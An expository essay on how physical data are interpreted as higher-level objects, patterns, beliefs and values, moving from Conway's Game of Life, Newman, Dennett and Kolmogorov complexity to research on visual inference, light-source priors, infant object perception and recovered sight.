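# The interpretation problem: how physical events are read as objects, files, beliefs and values

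## What the interpretation problem is

A physical description of a system lists its basic states, such as the number of photons that reach each point of a retina, the charge on each patch of a disk, or the voltage in each part of a circuit. People usually describe the same systems in terms of chairs, files, programs, beliefs and values. The interpretation problem is the question of what justifies moving from the first kind of description to the second. The physical facts alone do not seem to determine the second description, because the same facts often fit several interpretations. People who choose one rely on something more, such as an expectation about what is likely or a rule for decoding.

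Interpretation is difficult in most real cases partly because nobody knows all the physics. We do know all the physics of the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Horton Conway devised in 1970.

### A glider and its cells

Life runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonals, and time advances in steps. A cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state at the next step. A cell with exactly three on will be on, and a cell with any other number will be off. In *Real Patterns*, an essay on whether beliefs really exist, Dennett (1991) stresses that this one law allows perfect prediction, because nothing in the grid is hidden and nothing happens by chance.

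Here is one corner of an otherwise empty grid at five successive moments, with # for a cell that is on:

```
Step 0    Step 1    Step 2    Step 3    Step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

The law produces each picture from the one before. At step 0 the top live cell has only one live neighbour, so it turns off, while the empty cell at the left of the second row has three, so it turns on. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. Only one cell is on at both step 0 and step 4, and it is off at step 3.

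Players call the shape a glider and say that it travels southeast. The law mentions only cells, which stay in place and switch on and off. Dennett describes the change of vocabulary as a shift in what there is to talk about. In terms of cells, nothing moves, while in the players' terms a single glider persists, changes shape as it goes, and may meet an "eater", another configuration, which destroys it in four steps. *Realism*, a Runestone Academy textbook chapter, points out that anyone who dismisses gliders as tricks of the eye, like constellations, would have to dismiss hurricanes too, since they are only patterns of air flow, and people, since they do not keep the same body cells through life.

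The philosopher Steinhart proposes an exact condition for calling the glider one moving thing: a stretch of Life history contains a "software object" if and only if some rule independent of the rule for cells generates its content. The glider has such a rule, since every four steps the same shape reappears one cell to the southeast. Anyone who knows this rule can predict that after 4,000 steps the glider will be 1,000 cells further on, without working through the steps between. Unlike the rule for cells, the glider's rule has exceptions, because stray debris may break the glider.

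The list of cells that are on and off is a *low-level description*, which describes a system by its basic physical or sensory states. "A glider is heading southeast" is a *high-level description* of the same system, in terms of things like objects, files, programs, beliefs or values. An *interpretation map* is a rule that assigns high-level descriptions to low-level states. For gliders, it might be a table of the sixteen arrangements of five live cells that form a glider (four phases for each of four directions of travel), with the instruction to report a glider wherever one of them stands clear of other live cells. Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* draws a comparison with a paper map, which needs a scale and a key before anyone can use it to learn about the land. Demski adds that a theorist must assume some form for reality before stating exactly how descriptions correspond to it. This is trivial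 in Life, where the form is a grid of cells that are on or off, but elsewhere it is a substantial assumption.

Even in Life, the map leaves open whether a single glider crosses the grid or a succession of momentary gliders appear, each replacing the last. No fact about any cell counts against the second reading. This is a case of *underdetermination*, in which several incompatible interpretations fit all the data equally well. The opposite is *identifiability*, in which enough data, given stated assumptions, leave only one interpretation, up to harmless relabelling (such as numbering the glider's phases from one instead of zero). If everyone agrees that a shape persists whenever each stage brings about the next and overlaps it, that assumption rules out the succession of momentary gliders, which the facts about the cells could not do alone.

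### Newman's objection to Russell

A good map must do more than preserve structure, that is, make the relations among the high-level things mirror relations among the low-level ones. The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 how little preserving structure requires. He was criticizing Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which argues that physics reveals the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, but nothing about the intrinsic character of whatever has that structure. Two systems share a structure in this sense when their members can be paired so that a relation holds between two members of one system exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other.

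Newman's argument needs only a few steps.

1. Take the claim in its pure form: there is some relation R among the unobserved things which gives them the structure S.
2. Draw a diagram of S, with a set D of points and arrows between some of them.
3. Take any collection A that has as many members as D, and pair each point x in D with its own member f(x) of A. Any pairing will do.
4. Define R by copying the arrows: f(x) bears R to f(y) exactly when an arrow runs from x to y. In symbols, R = {(f(x), f(y)) : x → y in D}.

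In logic a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so R exists, and A has structure S under R. The argument depends only on how many members A has. A larger collection also works, because we can use part of it. So if we claim only that the world has a certain structure, we are claiming no more than that it contains enough things.

The four phases of a glider, for example, follow one another in a ring. So do a spoon, the planet Mars, the number seven and last Tuesday, under the relation that holds from the spoon to Mars, from Mars to seven, from seven to Tuesday, from Tuesday to the spoon, and nowhere else. One natural objection is that this is not a real relation. Newman agreed that some such objection is needed, but pointed out that anyone who says only some relations count, perhaps the causal or spatial ones, claims to know something about the world besides its structure. Russell conceded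 the point in a letter to Newman. He explained that he had not meant to say that structure is all we know, because he had assumed that the physical world is continuous in space and time with the world we perceive.

The same construction works on interpretation maps. Suppose a Life grid flickers without any visible order and never repeats a state. Someone can list its states one by one and write the position of an imaginary glider beside each. The list is a map, and under it the flicker "contains" a glider. Hilary Putnam later proved a theorem of this kind about automata and ordinary physical objects. A *trivial interpretation* is one that fits only because the map was built to contain the answer. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* objects that anyone drawing up such a map for a computation has to carry out the computation elsewhere. The objection seems right, but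 it assumes we can tell how much of the answer is in the map and how much is in the system.

### Dennett's test

Dennett argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is "more efficient than the bit map", whether or not anyone ever finds that description. His example is a set of six frames, each a grid of 900 dots. The same program makes every frame by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to form a row of black bars. He then adds random noise, more to some frames than to others. Sending a frame dot by dot, as a bit map, always takes 900 bits. The cleanest frame can be sent in far fewer bits as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 …". For the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that this method saves nothing, so by Dennett's test that frame has no bars in it, even though the same program made it.

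The glider passes the test easily. On a grid of a thousand cells by a thousand, it takes about 20 bits to name one cell, so listing a glider's five cells takes about 100. With the table of sixteen arrangements, it takes only 20 bits for the glider's place and 4 for its arrangement. For a hundred gliders, this saves several thousand bits, well over the number needed to send the table once. The spoon and its companions fail, and so does the map for the flickering grid, because it is as long as the history it is supposed to explain.

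When a Life grid is followed over time, talk of gliders saves calculation. It can hardly shorten an exact description of the whole history, because the first state and the law already fix every later state. Dennett does not clearly separate these two kinds of saving. His largest example is a computer that plays chess. Enthusiasts have shown that gliders and other parts could in principle make up a universal computer on the Life grid, about 10¹³ cells in size, and such a computer could be programmed to play chess. Someone who saw it as a chess player (who took up what Dennett calls the intentional stance) could guess its next move in their head instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. The guess might be wrong, because the program may play badly or debris may drift in.

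Dennett also accepts that one set of data may hold several real patterns. He imagines two gamblers who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no ground for declaring one of them wrong. This kind of underdetermination does not trouble him. Both readings are useful, and the choice between them depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation is practical.

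### Shorter in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language, as Dennett's own frames show. In a frame with 25% noise, 225 of the 900 dots are wrong. Listing them by number takes about 10 bits each, or 2,250 bits in all, while the bitmap takes only 900. A code designed for scattered errors can identify the same dots in about 730 bits. The bars therefore count as real under the second code but not the first. Dennett requires only that *some* efficient description exist, which does not settle whether the bars are real until someone specifies which languages count.

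The standard tool here is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x): the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the data x. Petersen, another philosopher who builds on Dennett, defines it relative to a chosen universal machine, that is, a computer able to imitate any other when given a suitable program. Programmers know the resulting difficulty well. As Ben Goertzel's *Structure of Intelligence* (1993) notes, a program that is short in Pascal may be long in Cobol. Universality limits the damage, however. Let U and V be two universal machines, and let c be the length of a program that makes U imitate V. Put that program in front of the shortest V-program for x, and the result is a program for x on U. So

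K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The same argument works in the other direction, so if c is now the length of the longer translating program, K_U(x) and K_V(x) never differ by more than c. This *additive constant* depends on the two machines and not on x. If c is ten thousand bits and the data are a billion bits long, the choice of language hardly matters. *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, by the computer scientist Aaronson, therefore treats K, once the language is fixed, as a clear and observer-independent measure of whether a string has any pattern, though it stresses that no program can compute K in general.

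The same measure yields a way to rank hypotheses. A *prior* is the probabilities a reasoner gives to hypotheses before considering the data. A *simplicity prior* favours hypotheses with short descriptions, usually by halving the weight for every extra bit in the shortest program. A difference of c bits between languages can then change the relative weight of a hypothesis by a factor of up to 2ᶜ. This has little effect when the reasoner has plenty of evidence, but when evidence is scarce it may determine which hypothesis the reasoner favours.

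For short data, the constant can be large enough to make the test useless. Take any frame of pure noise and design a universal machine V that prints that frame if its input begins with 0, and runs the rest of the input as a program for U if it begins with 1. On V, the noise frame has a description one bit long. Dennett foresaw a cruder version of this trick, which gives every frame a name. He answered that a general system needs names for all possible frames, and that these names will on average be as long as the frames. His answer doesn't rule out V, which is fully general and shortens the description of the chosen frame while describing every other frame with at most one bit more than U needs.

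V is rigged in the same way as a trivial interpretation, because the frame is built into it. V can imitate U with one extra bit, while U needs a description of the entire frame to imitate V. This is a reason to prefer U, but it helps only when the difference is that large, and it is little help in choosing between Pascal and Cobol. In any language, fewer than one frame in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the bitmap, because there are too few short descriptions. The choice of language can therefore change which frames count as patterned, but it cannot make patterns common. Whoever applies Dennett's test adds a language to the physical facts and has to defend that choice on other grounds, by showing that the language suits much other data as well or that nobody built it with this case in mind.

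McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, raises a harder objection that does not depend on language. He starts from the observation that any set of data is the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder. Scientists use such decompositions. For example, oceanographers divide measurements of sea height into a large ellipsoid, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys, which they attribute to uneven gravity, and small local differences, which come from tides and winds. McAllister argues that compression cannot be used to identify which patterns have causes in the world. Suppose that one structure causes pattern P, and that nothing causes pattern Q. An experimenter could change the other influences on the data so that Q compresses the new data better than P, even though the cause of P is still acting. In his view, prediction cannot be used to identify them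 either, because every pattern recurs in new data with some level of noise, and any cut-off for noise is a convention. He concludes that all patterns are real.

McAllister's argument does separate two questions that Dennett combines under the word "real": whether a pattern is present in the data, and whether some distinct thing in the world produced it. Dennett had already accepted the consequence that McAllister finds unacceptable when he denied that the swamped frame contains bars. McAllister's own conclusion depends on the doubtful assumption that each part of a sum must have its own cause. The length of a five-metre plank can also be written as 1,000 metres plus −995 metres, but nothing need have caused the 1,000. If every such part counts as real, calling a pattern real is as uninformative as Russell's claim about structure. Other philosophers have tried to make the test stricter. James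 Ladyman and Don Ross require, roughly, that no other pattern give the same predictions using fewer resources, including computing time. Suñé and Martínez derive a criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data when given some other information.

### Starting from concepts already in use

Short descriptions do not yet describe anything familiar. Imagine a Life grid so large that creatures have evolved on it that talk, remember and refer to things around them. An onlooker outside the grid has only the state of every cell at every step, though they can follow every mechanism and may feel that no mystery remains. The concepts "creature", "memory" and "reference" appear nowhere in that record. To find them, the onlooker must start with these concepts as people already use them, propose ways to match them to arrangements of cells, and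 judge how well each proposal fits.

In science, words have often been in use before they had a physical definition. People knew water as the drinkable stuff in rivers long before they had a chemical formula, and the claim that water is H₂O made sense only because it was about that stuff. Similarly, the usual reason for believing any physical theory is that it predicts what experimenters observe. Anyone who gives that reason needs a notion of an observation, and a list of particle positions does not supply one.

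A physicalist can reply that none of this makes physics incomplete. "Transparent" has an everyday definition, that one can see things through it, and a physical one in terms of light, and a full account contains both. A researcher could define "observer" in the same way by watching many people deal with their surroundings, scanning their brains, and finding a scheme for reading the brain states under which they track what is there. The reply is right that high-level things need not be extra ingredients of the world, and the onlooker need not suppose that gliders or creatures are anything more than cells. But to find such a scheme, the researcher must already be able to recognise successful tracking. The proposal therefore describes how an interpretation might be added to the physical description, but does not remove the need to add one.

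The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith took the general point furthest in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996). He argues that taking the world to contain objects is an achievement of the creatures who live in it, and that the world does not come already divided into objects. He also named a mistake that students of computers are prone to, the "inscription error", in which a theorist writes their own assumptions about what exists into a system and then reads them back as if they were discoveries. For example, if a program draws a labelled box around every glider, its author had already decided that gliders are objects, so the boxes are not evidence that they are.

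### Bridge hypotheses

So far the onlooker has stood outside the grid and seen all of it. People are inside the world they study and sense only a little of it. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013), which develops ideas of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, models this position with an imaginary reasoner, Cai. Cai sees patches of cyan, magenta and yellow in groups of four: CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY. Cai supposes that it is the central tile of a three-by-three grid whose tiles are black, white or gray, and that the four patches in each group come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east.

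Hypothesis A has a simple rule of perception: black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and gray tiles look magenta. To fit the data, it needs complicated laws. Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a gray one turns black. Black tiles between white ones turn white, though this rule also has an exception. Hypothesis B has one simple law, that neighbouring gray and white tiles swap and nothing else changes. But it needs an odd rule of perception, in which a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as a black one would. When the third group shows cyan in the north, the tile there is black under A and gray under B. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they make different predictions about what it will see next.

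A *bridge hypothesis* is an assumption that links a reasoner's own sensory data to states of the world it models. Any reasoner who tests models by their predictions needs one, because the models are about tiles (or atoms) and the data are about colours, so a model predicts no data until a rule connects the two. But the choice of bridge can also make an interpretation trivial. Bensinger notes that if the bridge may be as complicated as one likes, the whole universe might be a single apricot, with a separate rule tying each of its atoms to some part of one's experience. If the bridge must be as simple as possible, the world turns out to consist of objects shaped exactly like one's own mental states. A sensible reasoner therefore weighs the complexity of the bridge together with that of the physics. The total still depends on the language used to measure both, and for Cai's four groups of colours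 the choice of language could determine whether A or B has the lower total. More data may separate A from B, since their predictions differ, but nothing Cai sees will separate two hypotheses that make all the same predictions.

An interpreter of physical events has to add different assumptions in different cases. The eye and brain rely on a prior about how surfaces and lighting usually behave when they turn light into separate objects. Reading charges on a disk as letters requires decoding conventions. Someone who denies that a rock runs a word processor will probably appeal to causal constraints, which require a mapping from the rock's states to the program's states to hold for what the rock would have done as well as for what it did. Interpreters use simplicity in nearly every case, often to choose between readings that fit the evidence equally well. To understand a stranger's language,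 an interpreter relies on the *principle of charity*, the rule that one should attribute mostly true beliefs and mostly reasonable conduct to the person interpreted. Inferring values from behaviour requires a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as rational or valued that observation alone cannot supply. For example, a man who loses at chess every evening may want to win but play badly, or he may want to lose and choose his moves skilfully to do so.

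## How the eye and brain get distinct objects from light

A person looking round a room has far less information than someone watching a Life grid from outside, who can read off the state of every cell. Light from a lamp or the sun bounces off the surfaces in the room, and the lens of the eye focuses some of it onto the retina, a thin sheet of light-sensitive cells. Each of these cells responds to the light that reaches it, regardless of which surface the light came from or how far it travelled. Yet people can see a grey cup in shadow in front of a white wall.

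Researchers call the task of working back from the image to the scene *inverse optics*. Kersten (1997), in *Inverse 3-D graphics*, compares it with computer graphics. A graphics program computes a picture from shapes, materials and light sources. Vision starts from the picture, and in general the computation can't be reversed, because many scenes produce the same picture. Mathematicians call this problem *ill-posed*, which here means that the data do not single out one solution.

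### One measurement, many scenes

Suppose the light reaching the eye from one patch of a scene (its *luminance*) measures 40 in some unit. Luminance is the patch's *reflectance*, the fraction of light its surface sends back, multiplied by the illumination falling on it. A luminance of 40 could therefore come from white paper in dim light (0.8 × 50), a grey card in brighter light (0.4 × 100), or a dark cloth in strong light (0.2 × 200).

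Measuring more patches does not help by itself. An image of a million points gives a million equations, each of the form

I(x, y) = r(x, y) × s(x, y),

where I is the luminance, r the reflectance and s the illumination. There are two million unknowns. Choose any pattern of illumination that is bright enough to keep every reflectance at or below 1, divide the image by it, and the result is a pattern of reflectance that reproduces the image exactly. As Adelson and Pentland (1996), in *The perception of shading and reflectance*, point out, nothing can undo the multiplication, so any method of separating the two factors has to assume some regularity in the natural world.

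A sharp change in luminance can come from a change of paint or from a fold, because the two faces of a folded card meet the light at different angles. An older theory attributed sharp changes to paint and gradual ones to lighting, which works for grey patches on a flat board but fails for the folded card. Adelson and Pentland drew two arrays of nine grey parallelograms, with the same greys in the same order, that differ only in the direction of the slant. People see one edge as a change of paint and another as a fold in the first array, and the reverse in the second. When observers matched the central patch for apparent reflectance, they chose very different greys for the two arrays, so the difference must come from how they read the shape as a whole.

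Shape raises a similar difficulty. For a matt surface under one distant lamp, the illumination is

s = λ N · L,

where λ is the strength of the lamp, L is the direction towards it, and N is the direction in which the surface faces at that point. Neither direction appears in the image. Nor does depth. A cup twice as large and twice as far away projects an image of the same size. Adelson and Pentland picture the corners of a drawn figure as beads on rods that point away from the viewer. Each bead can slide to any depth, and the drawing stays the same.

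Some of these ambiguities combine. Reversing every depth turns a bump into a dent and changes the sign of the horizontal and vertical parts of the surface normal N. Moving the lamp from above to below and from left to right changes the sign of the same parts of the light direction L, so N · L does not change. A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below therefore give the same shading. Where one object stands in front of another, the image contains no light from the hidden part. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, a review of how the brain handles such cases, notes that the hidden part could be completed in infinitely many ways.

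### The painter, the lighting designer and the metalworker

To show how a perceiver might choose among the possible scenes, Adelson and Pentland imagine a workshop that builds stage sets. A customer brings in one of the arrays of nine parallelograms and asks for a scene that looks like it. The painter can paint nine parallelograms on a flat sheet. The lighting designer can leave the sheet white and aim nine shaped spotlights at it. The metalworker can cut and bend plain metal into an odd shape whose facets catch the light in the right way, though only from one viewing position. A supervisor proposes a square sheet with stripes of two greys, folded into a zigzag, which is what most people see immediately.

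Each job has a fixed price. Cuts and bends cost $2 at right angles and $5 at other angles. Painting a rectangle costs $5, and painting any other polygon costs $5 a side. A floodlight costs $5, a custom spotlight $30 and the supervisor $30.

| Scene | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Painter's | Nine four-sided polygons, one rectangle to cut, one floodlight | $193 |
| Lighting designer's | One rectangle to cut, nine custom spotlights | $278 |
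| Metalworker's | 24 odd cuts, six odd bends, one floodlight | $155 |
| Supervisor's | One rectangle to cut, three to paint, two right-angled bends, one floodlight, the supervisor's fee | $62 |

The chapter's total of $47 for the last scene counts one painted rectangle instead of three and omits the floodlight. At the chapter's prices, the correct total is $62, which is still by far the lowest.

The painter's scene resembles the trivial interpretations of the previous section. A painting or a slide projection can explain any image by copying it, but the explanation is then about as long as the image. Adelson and Pentland conclude that such explanations need a heavy penalty, but not one so heavy that they are never used, because the world does contain paintings and projectors.

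They also admit that they chose the prices to make the story work. The result depends on those prices. If a custom spotlight cost $5 instead of $30, the lighting designer would win at $53, and the customer would "see" a white sheet under nine spotlights. They suggest three ways to find better prices: adjust them until the winning scene matches what people report, run experiments to measure the prices that people implicitly use, or work out how often each kind of scene produces each kind of image. The first two would describe human vision, but only the third would provide evidence about whether human vision is right.

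Scoring possible scenes also doesn't provide a way to find the best one, and there are far too many to try them all. Adelson and Pentland wrote a program that divides the work in a fixed order. It first treats the picture as a flat painting. One part then looks for the simplest three-dimensional shape that fits the outlines, a second moves a single lamp to account for as many edges as possible, and a third explains whatever remains as paint. Rensink (1996), in *The world, the brain, and the speed of sight*, considers this ordering the real proposal, since using a supervisor or having specialists work alone would be too inefficient. Given a picture of the zigzag, the program found square panels, right-angled folds and two greys. It found the zigzag with every depth reversed and the lamp below just as readily. The two interpretations score equally, and people who stare at the picture also see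 it switch between them.

### From prices to probabilities

The price list is a prior in another form. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of data, gives

p(scene | image) ∝ p(image | scene) × p(scene).

The first factor on the right, the *likelihood*, is the probability of getting this image if the scene is really there. Seen from the right place, all four of the workshop's scenes produce the image exactly, so they have equal likelihoods and only the prior p(scene) can separate them. To turn prices into priors, let every k dollars halve the probability:

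p(scene) ∝ 2^(−price/k).

Adding prices then corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the cheapest scene is the most probable. The folded sheet costs $93 less than the metalworker's scene, which makes it about 630 times as probable if k is $10 and around 10²⁸ times as probable if k is $1. The exchange rate k does not change which scene is most probable, but it determines how sure the perceiver should be. When the prices count bits of description, this is the simplicity prior again.

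Two details of the workshop fit the translation badly. The metalworker's scene works from only one viewpoint, so if the perceiver does not know where they are standing relative to it, its likelihood is tiny and it would lose even without a high price. The supervisor's fee represents the effort of finding the answer rather than anything in the scene. That effort matters to a brain with limited time, but it has no bearing on how probable folded, painted sheets are.

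In the 1860s, the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that people see whatever objects would normally have to be there to produce the impression on their nerves. For example, when someone presses gently on the outer corner of a closed eye, they see a spot of light towards the nose, because the pressure excites nerves that are normally excited by light from that direction. Helmholtz called the process *unconscious inference*. He compared it to reasoning from past experience, but held that people cannot observe it, or stop it even when they know its conclusion is false.

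A demonstration by the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte and his colleagues illustrates the last point. They took a figure with a gap in the middle and repeatedly covered and uncovered that part. People said the figure looked like an ordinary triangle whenever the middle was covered, although they had just seen its actual shape. If people see the triangle by inference, that inference ignores some of what they know.

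### The assumption that light comes from above

A picture of a shaded disc usually looks like a bump if it is brighter at the top and like a dent if it is brighter at the bottom. Either disc could show either shape, depending on where the light comes from, so people seem to assume that it comes from overhead. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, tested whether experience could change this assumption. Observers looked with one eye at discs shaded in various directions and said whether each was a bump or a dent. Their answers showed which direction each observer assumed the light came from, which was roughly overhead.

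The observers then trained with discs that they could touch as well as see. The discs that felt like bumps were those that would be bumps if the light came from 30 degrees to one side of the direction the observer had originally assumed. When the observers went back to judging by sight alone, the direction they assumed had shifted slightly towards the new one. Their judgments of how light or dark a surface was also changed, in a separate task on which they had not trained. The change in the separate task is better evidence that they had revised an assumption about the light, because in the disc task they could have merely learned to answer differently about discs.

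Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, describe how to measure the assumption. A disc that is brightest in direction θ is a bump if the light comes from θ and a dent if it comes from the opposite side. In odds,

bump : dent = p(light from θ) × p(bump) : p(light from θ + 180°) × p(dent).

Each observer made 192 judgments, eight for each of 24 shading directions, and the experimenters found the distribution of light directions that best predicted the answers. On average, the fitted model accounted for 92% of the variance.

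They then compared three kinds of training, again with a shift of 30 degrees. Eleven observers touched the objects while viewing them with one eye, and the light direction they assumed shifted within the first three-hour session. Another eleven touched the objects and also saw them in stereo, which shows depth directly. They had more information but learned much less, and only their last test on the second day differed reliably from where they had started. Ten more observers did not touch the objects and saw them in stereo only occasionally, after first judging them by shading. They learned as well as the first group. Adams and colleagues conclude that the learning comes from seeing an object wrongly and then having to see it differently, which continuous stereo vision prevents.

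The effect was still there days later, although the observers had presumably spent the time in between under ordinary overhead light. They may have learned where the light comes from in that laboratory. *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts* supports this interpretation. After a few hours of training, observers in that study assumed that red light came from roughly overhead and green light from a direction shifted by 10 degrees.

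People therefore do not all share one assumption about where light comes from. *Where is the light?* (2009) estimated each observer's full distribution of assumed light directions. The distributions all differed, but each gave some weight to every direction, and they usually peaked above and to the left. Champion and Adams, in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, found that training by touch shifted the assumed light direction when people judged shapes, but not when they searched for an odd disc among many. Either the brain stores more than one such assumption, or fast search relies on something that touch does not easily change.

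These experiments show that experience can adjust the expectation in adults, but not that experience created it. Touch corrected sight only because the observers' perceptual systems treated touch as more reliable, which is also an assumption, though usually a sound one in ordinary life.

### Infants and the partly hidden rod

To find out which assumptions come first, psychologists have studied perceivers with little experience. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested infants of about four months with a rod whose middle was behind a block. Adults see one rod. Infants can't say what they see, so the experiment measured how long they looked. Infants look less and less at something they see repeatedly, and longer when something new appears. Kellman and Spelke showed the rod and block until an infant's looking time had fallen by half. They then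 removed the block and showed, in turn, a complete rod and two pieces of rod with a gap where the block had been. An infant who had seen one rod behind the block should find the broken rod new and look at it longer.

In the first experiment, 16 infants saw the top and bottom of the rod slide from side to side together, and another 16 saw only the top move. In a second experiment, three more groups of 16 saw rods that stayed still. The table shows the average increase in looking time, in seconds, when each test object first appeared.

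| What the infants saw first | Complete rod | Broken rod |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends moving together behind the block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Only the top moving | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Still rod behind the block | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Still, complete rod in front of the block | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Still, broken rod in front of the block | 2.1 | −2.0 |

When the rod's visible ends moved together, the infants treated the complete rod as familiar and the broken one as new. For half of that group, the block hid a gap between two separate pieces. The light that reached the infants' eyes was the same whether or not there was a gap, so the infants supplied the connection between the ends themselves.

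When the rod was still, the infants showed no preference between the test objects, even though its two ends lined up and matched in colour and texture, which is enough for an adult to see a single rod. The last two rows rule out the explanation that they could not tell a complete rod from a broken one. In a third experiment, infants who had seen the still rod behind the block looked longer at two pieces separated by a gap *larger* than the block than at a complete rod. So they had noticed the visible ends, and apparently took the rod to continue behind the block in some unspecified way. Kellman and Spelke compare this to adults' impression of the space behind their own heads.

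The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century had held that people naturally see the simplest and most regular arrangement. The result for the still rod counts against this as an account of how object perception begins, and so did a test with a triangle, which is about as regular as a shape can be. Jean Piaget had held that infants learn to perceive objects by acting on them, over about two years. Four-month-olds have done very little of that. Kellman and Spelke suggest that infants may start with a general conception of objects as connected things that move independently of one another. (Young children also seem to expect a new word to name a whole object.)

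Later work from the same group narrowed the conception. *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth* found that infants see the ends of the rod as joined when it moves up and down, or towards and away from them, just as they do when it moves sideways. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues report in *Gestalt relations and object perception* that infants do not seem to use similarity or good form to find where one object stops and an adjacent one begins.

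It is less certain that the conception is innate, because four-month-olds already have a good deal of visual experience. Early studies found that newborns did not see the visible parts of the rod as connected. But newborns are also poor at detecting smooth motion, so Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, showed them a rod that jumped from place to place. These infants, on average 72 hours old, did perceive a connected rod. *Early development of object unity* (Valenza, 2011) reports further evidence from newborns, using displays in which even the object in front was an illusion produced by four separate fragments. The ability does not seem to be specific to humans. Regolin and Vallortigara reared newly hatched chicks with a red cardboard triangle, to which the chicks became attached as if to a mother, and found that chicks can recognise a partly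 hidden object.

Motion is only part of the explanation. *The development of contour processing*, a review, notes that infants do better when the object in front is narrow, which shared movement alone would not predict. *Development of Perceptual Completion in Infancy* contrasts the view that infants perceive unity as soon as they can tell one motion from another with the view that they must combine this ability with several others. The newborn studies suggest that infants perceive unity early, but they don't quite settle which view is right, because an infant might need only a few of those abilities for a display designed to be easy.

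### People who gain sight late

Unlike newborns, people who were born blind and gain sight as children or adults have handled objects for years, and can talk about what they see. *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness* (Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2009) describes three such people, studied in India after treatment. At first they divided pictures into too many pieces, taking patches of different colour or brightness for separate things. Edges that continued smoothly on the far side of another shape, or the way lines met at a corner, gave them almost no help in deciding which patches belonged together.

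When the parts of an object moved together, however, the patients saw them as one thing. Motion also helped them build representations that they later used to recognise objects in still pictures. After 10 to 18 months of seeing, they were much better at dividing up still images. They had known all along that the world contains solid objects, but they lacked a rule for telling which parts of an image come from the same one.

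According to MIT News (2009), the researchers suggest that the rule might develop from grouping by motion, which a new perceiver can do from the start. Patches that move together also tend to share a colour or line up with one another, so the brain can learn these correlations and then use colour and alignment when nothing moves. On this account, most of an adult's assumptions are learned, but learning them requires the assumption about motion to be in place first.

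The account fits both the infants and the patients, but three patients is a small sample, and surgery does not make eyes normal after years of blindness. Blurred vision alone could make fine cues such as corners hard to use. Outcomes varied in other cases. *Vision Following Extended Congenital Blindness* tested a woman, S.R.D., 20 years after she had surgery at age 12 and found her proficient at complex visual tasks, although her sight was not sharp. In *Development of Visual Memory Capacity Following Early-Onset and Extended Blindness*, 12 patients aged 8 to 22 remembered images poorly soon after surgery but about as well as a comparison group a year later. M.M., the subject of *A Lack of Experience-Dependent Plasticity After More Than a Decade*, was blind from age 3 to 46. More than ten years after regaining sight in one eye, he still had trouble with three-dimensional form, objects and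 faces. His age at the operation may explain the difference, but single cases are not enough to be sure.

### Gibson's moving observer

The American psychologist James J. Gibson rejected the problem that opens this section. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he argued that a frozen image on one retina is the wrong place to start, because animals look around, lean and walk. As they move, the light reaching their eyes changes in regular ways. For example, a nearer surface gradually covers the texture of a farther one at one edge and uncovers it at the other. Other features of the pattern stay constant, and Gibson held that these specify the layout of the surroundings. In his view, the observer only has to pick up this information and doesn't need to infer anything.

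Much of this is right. Anyone who walks past the workshop's four scenes can tell them apart within a step or two, since the painter's flat sheet doesn't change as a zigzag would and the metalworker's facets stop lining up. Infants also seem to respond to more than shifting patterns on the retina. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) found that real movement of a partly hidden object leads infants to see it as one object, but that displacement in the image in general does not.

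But movement reveals shape only with a further assumption. The computer scientist Shimon Ullman worked out the conditions in 1979. If we ignore perspective, each of four dots seen in three views could be at any depth in each view. Any choice of depths fits the images perfectly, even if the arrangement of dots changes shape from one view to the next. The images alone therefore allow infinitely many solutions, however long the observer keeps moving.

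If the dots belong to a rigid object and we measure positions from one of them, there are nine unknowns: the depths of the other three dots in the first view, and three numbers for the rotation leading to each of the two later views. Each later view gives two coordinates for each of the three dots, which makes twelve equations. Ullman proved that if the dots do not lie in one plane and the views are distinct, these equations have only one solution, apart from its mirror image in depth. This mirror ambiguity is also what makes the drawn zigzag flip. Ullman's proof is an identifiability result, and researchers have looked for similar results for machines that learn from images.

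Because there are more equations than unknowns, a set of dots that is changing shape will almost never fit a rigid solution by accident. A good fit is therefore evidence that the object is rigid, and the observer does not have to rely entirely on assuming it. This inference again depends on what is common in the world, because it works only if things seldom change shape in just the way that would imitate a rigid object. A cinema screen is an exception, since flat patches of light shift and change shape on it while the audience sees a solid car turning a corner.

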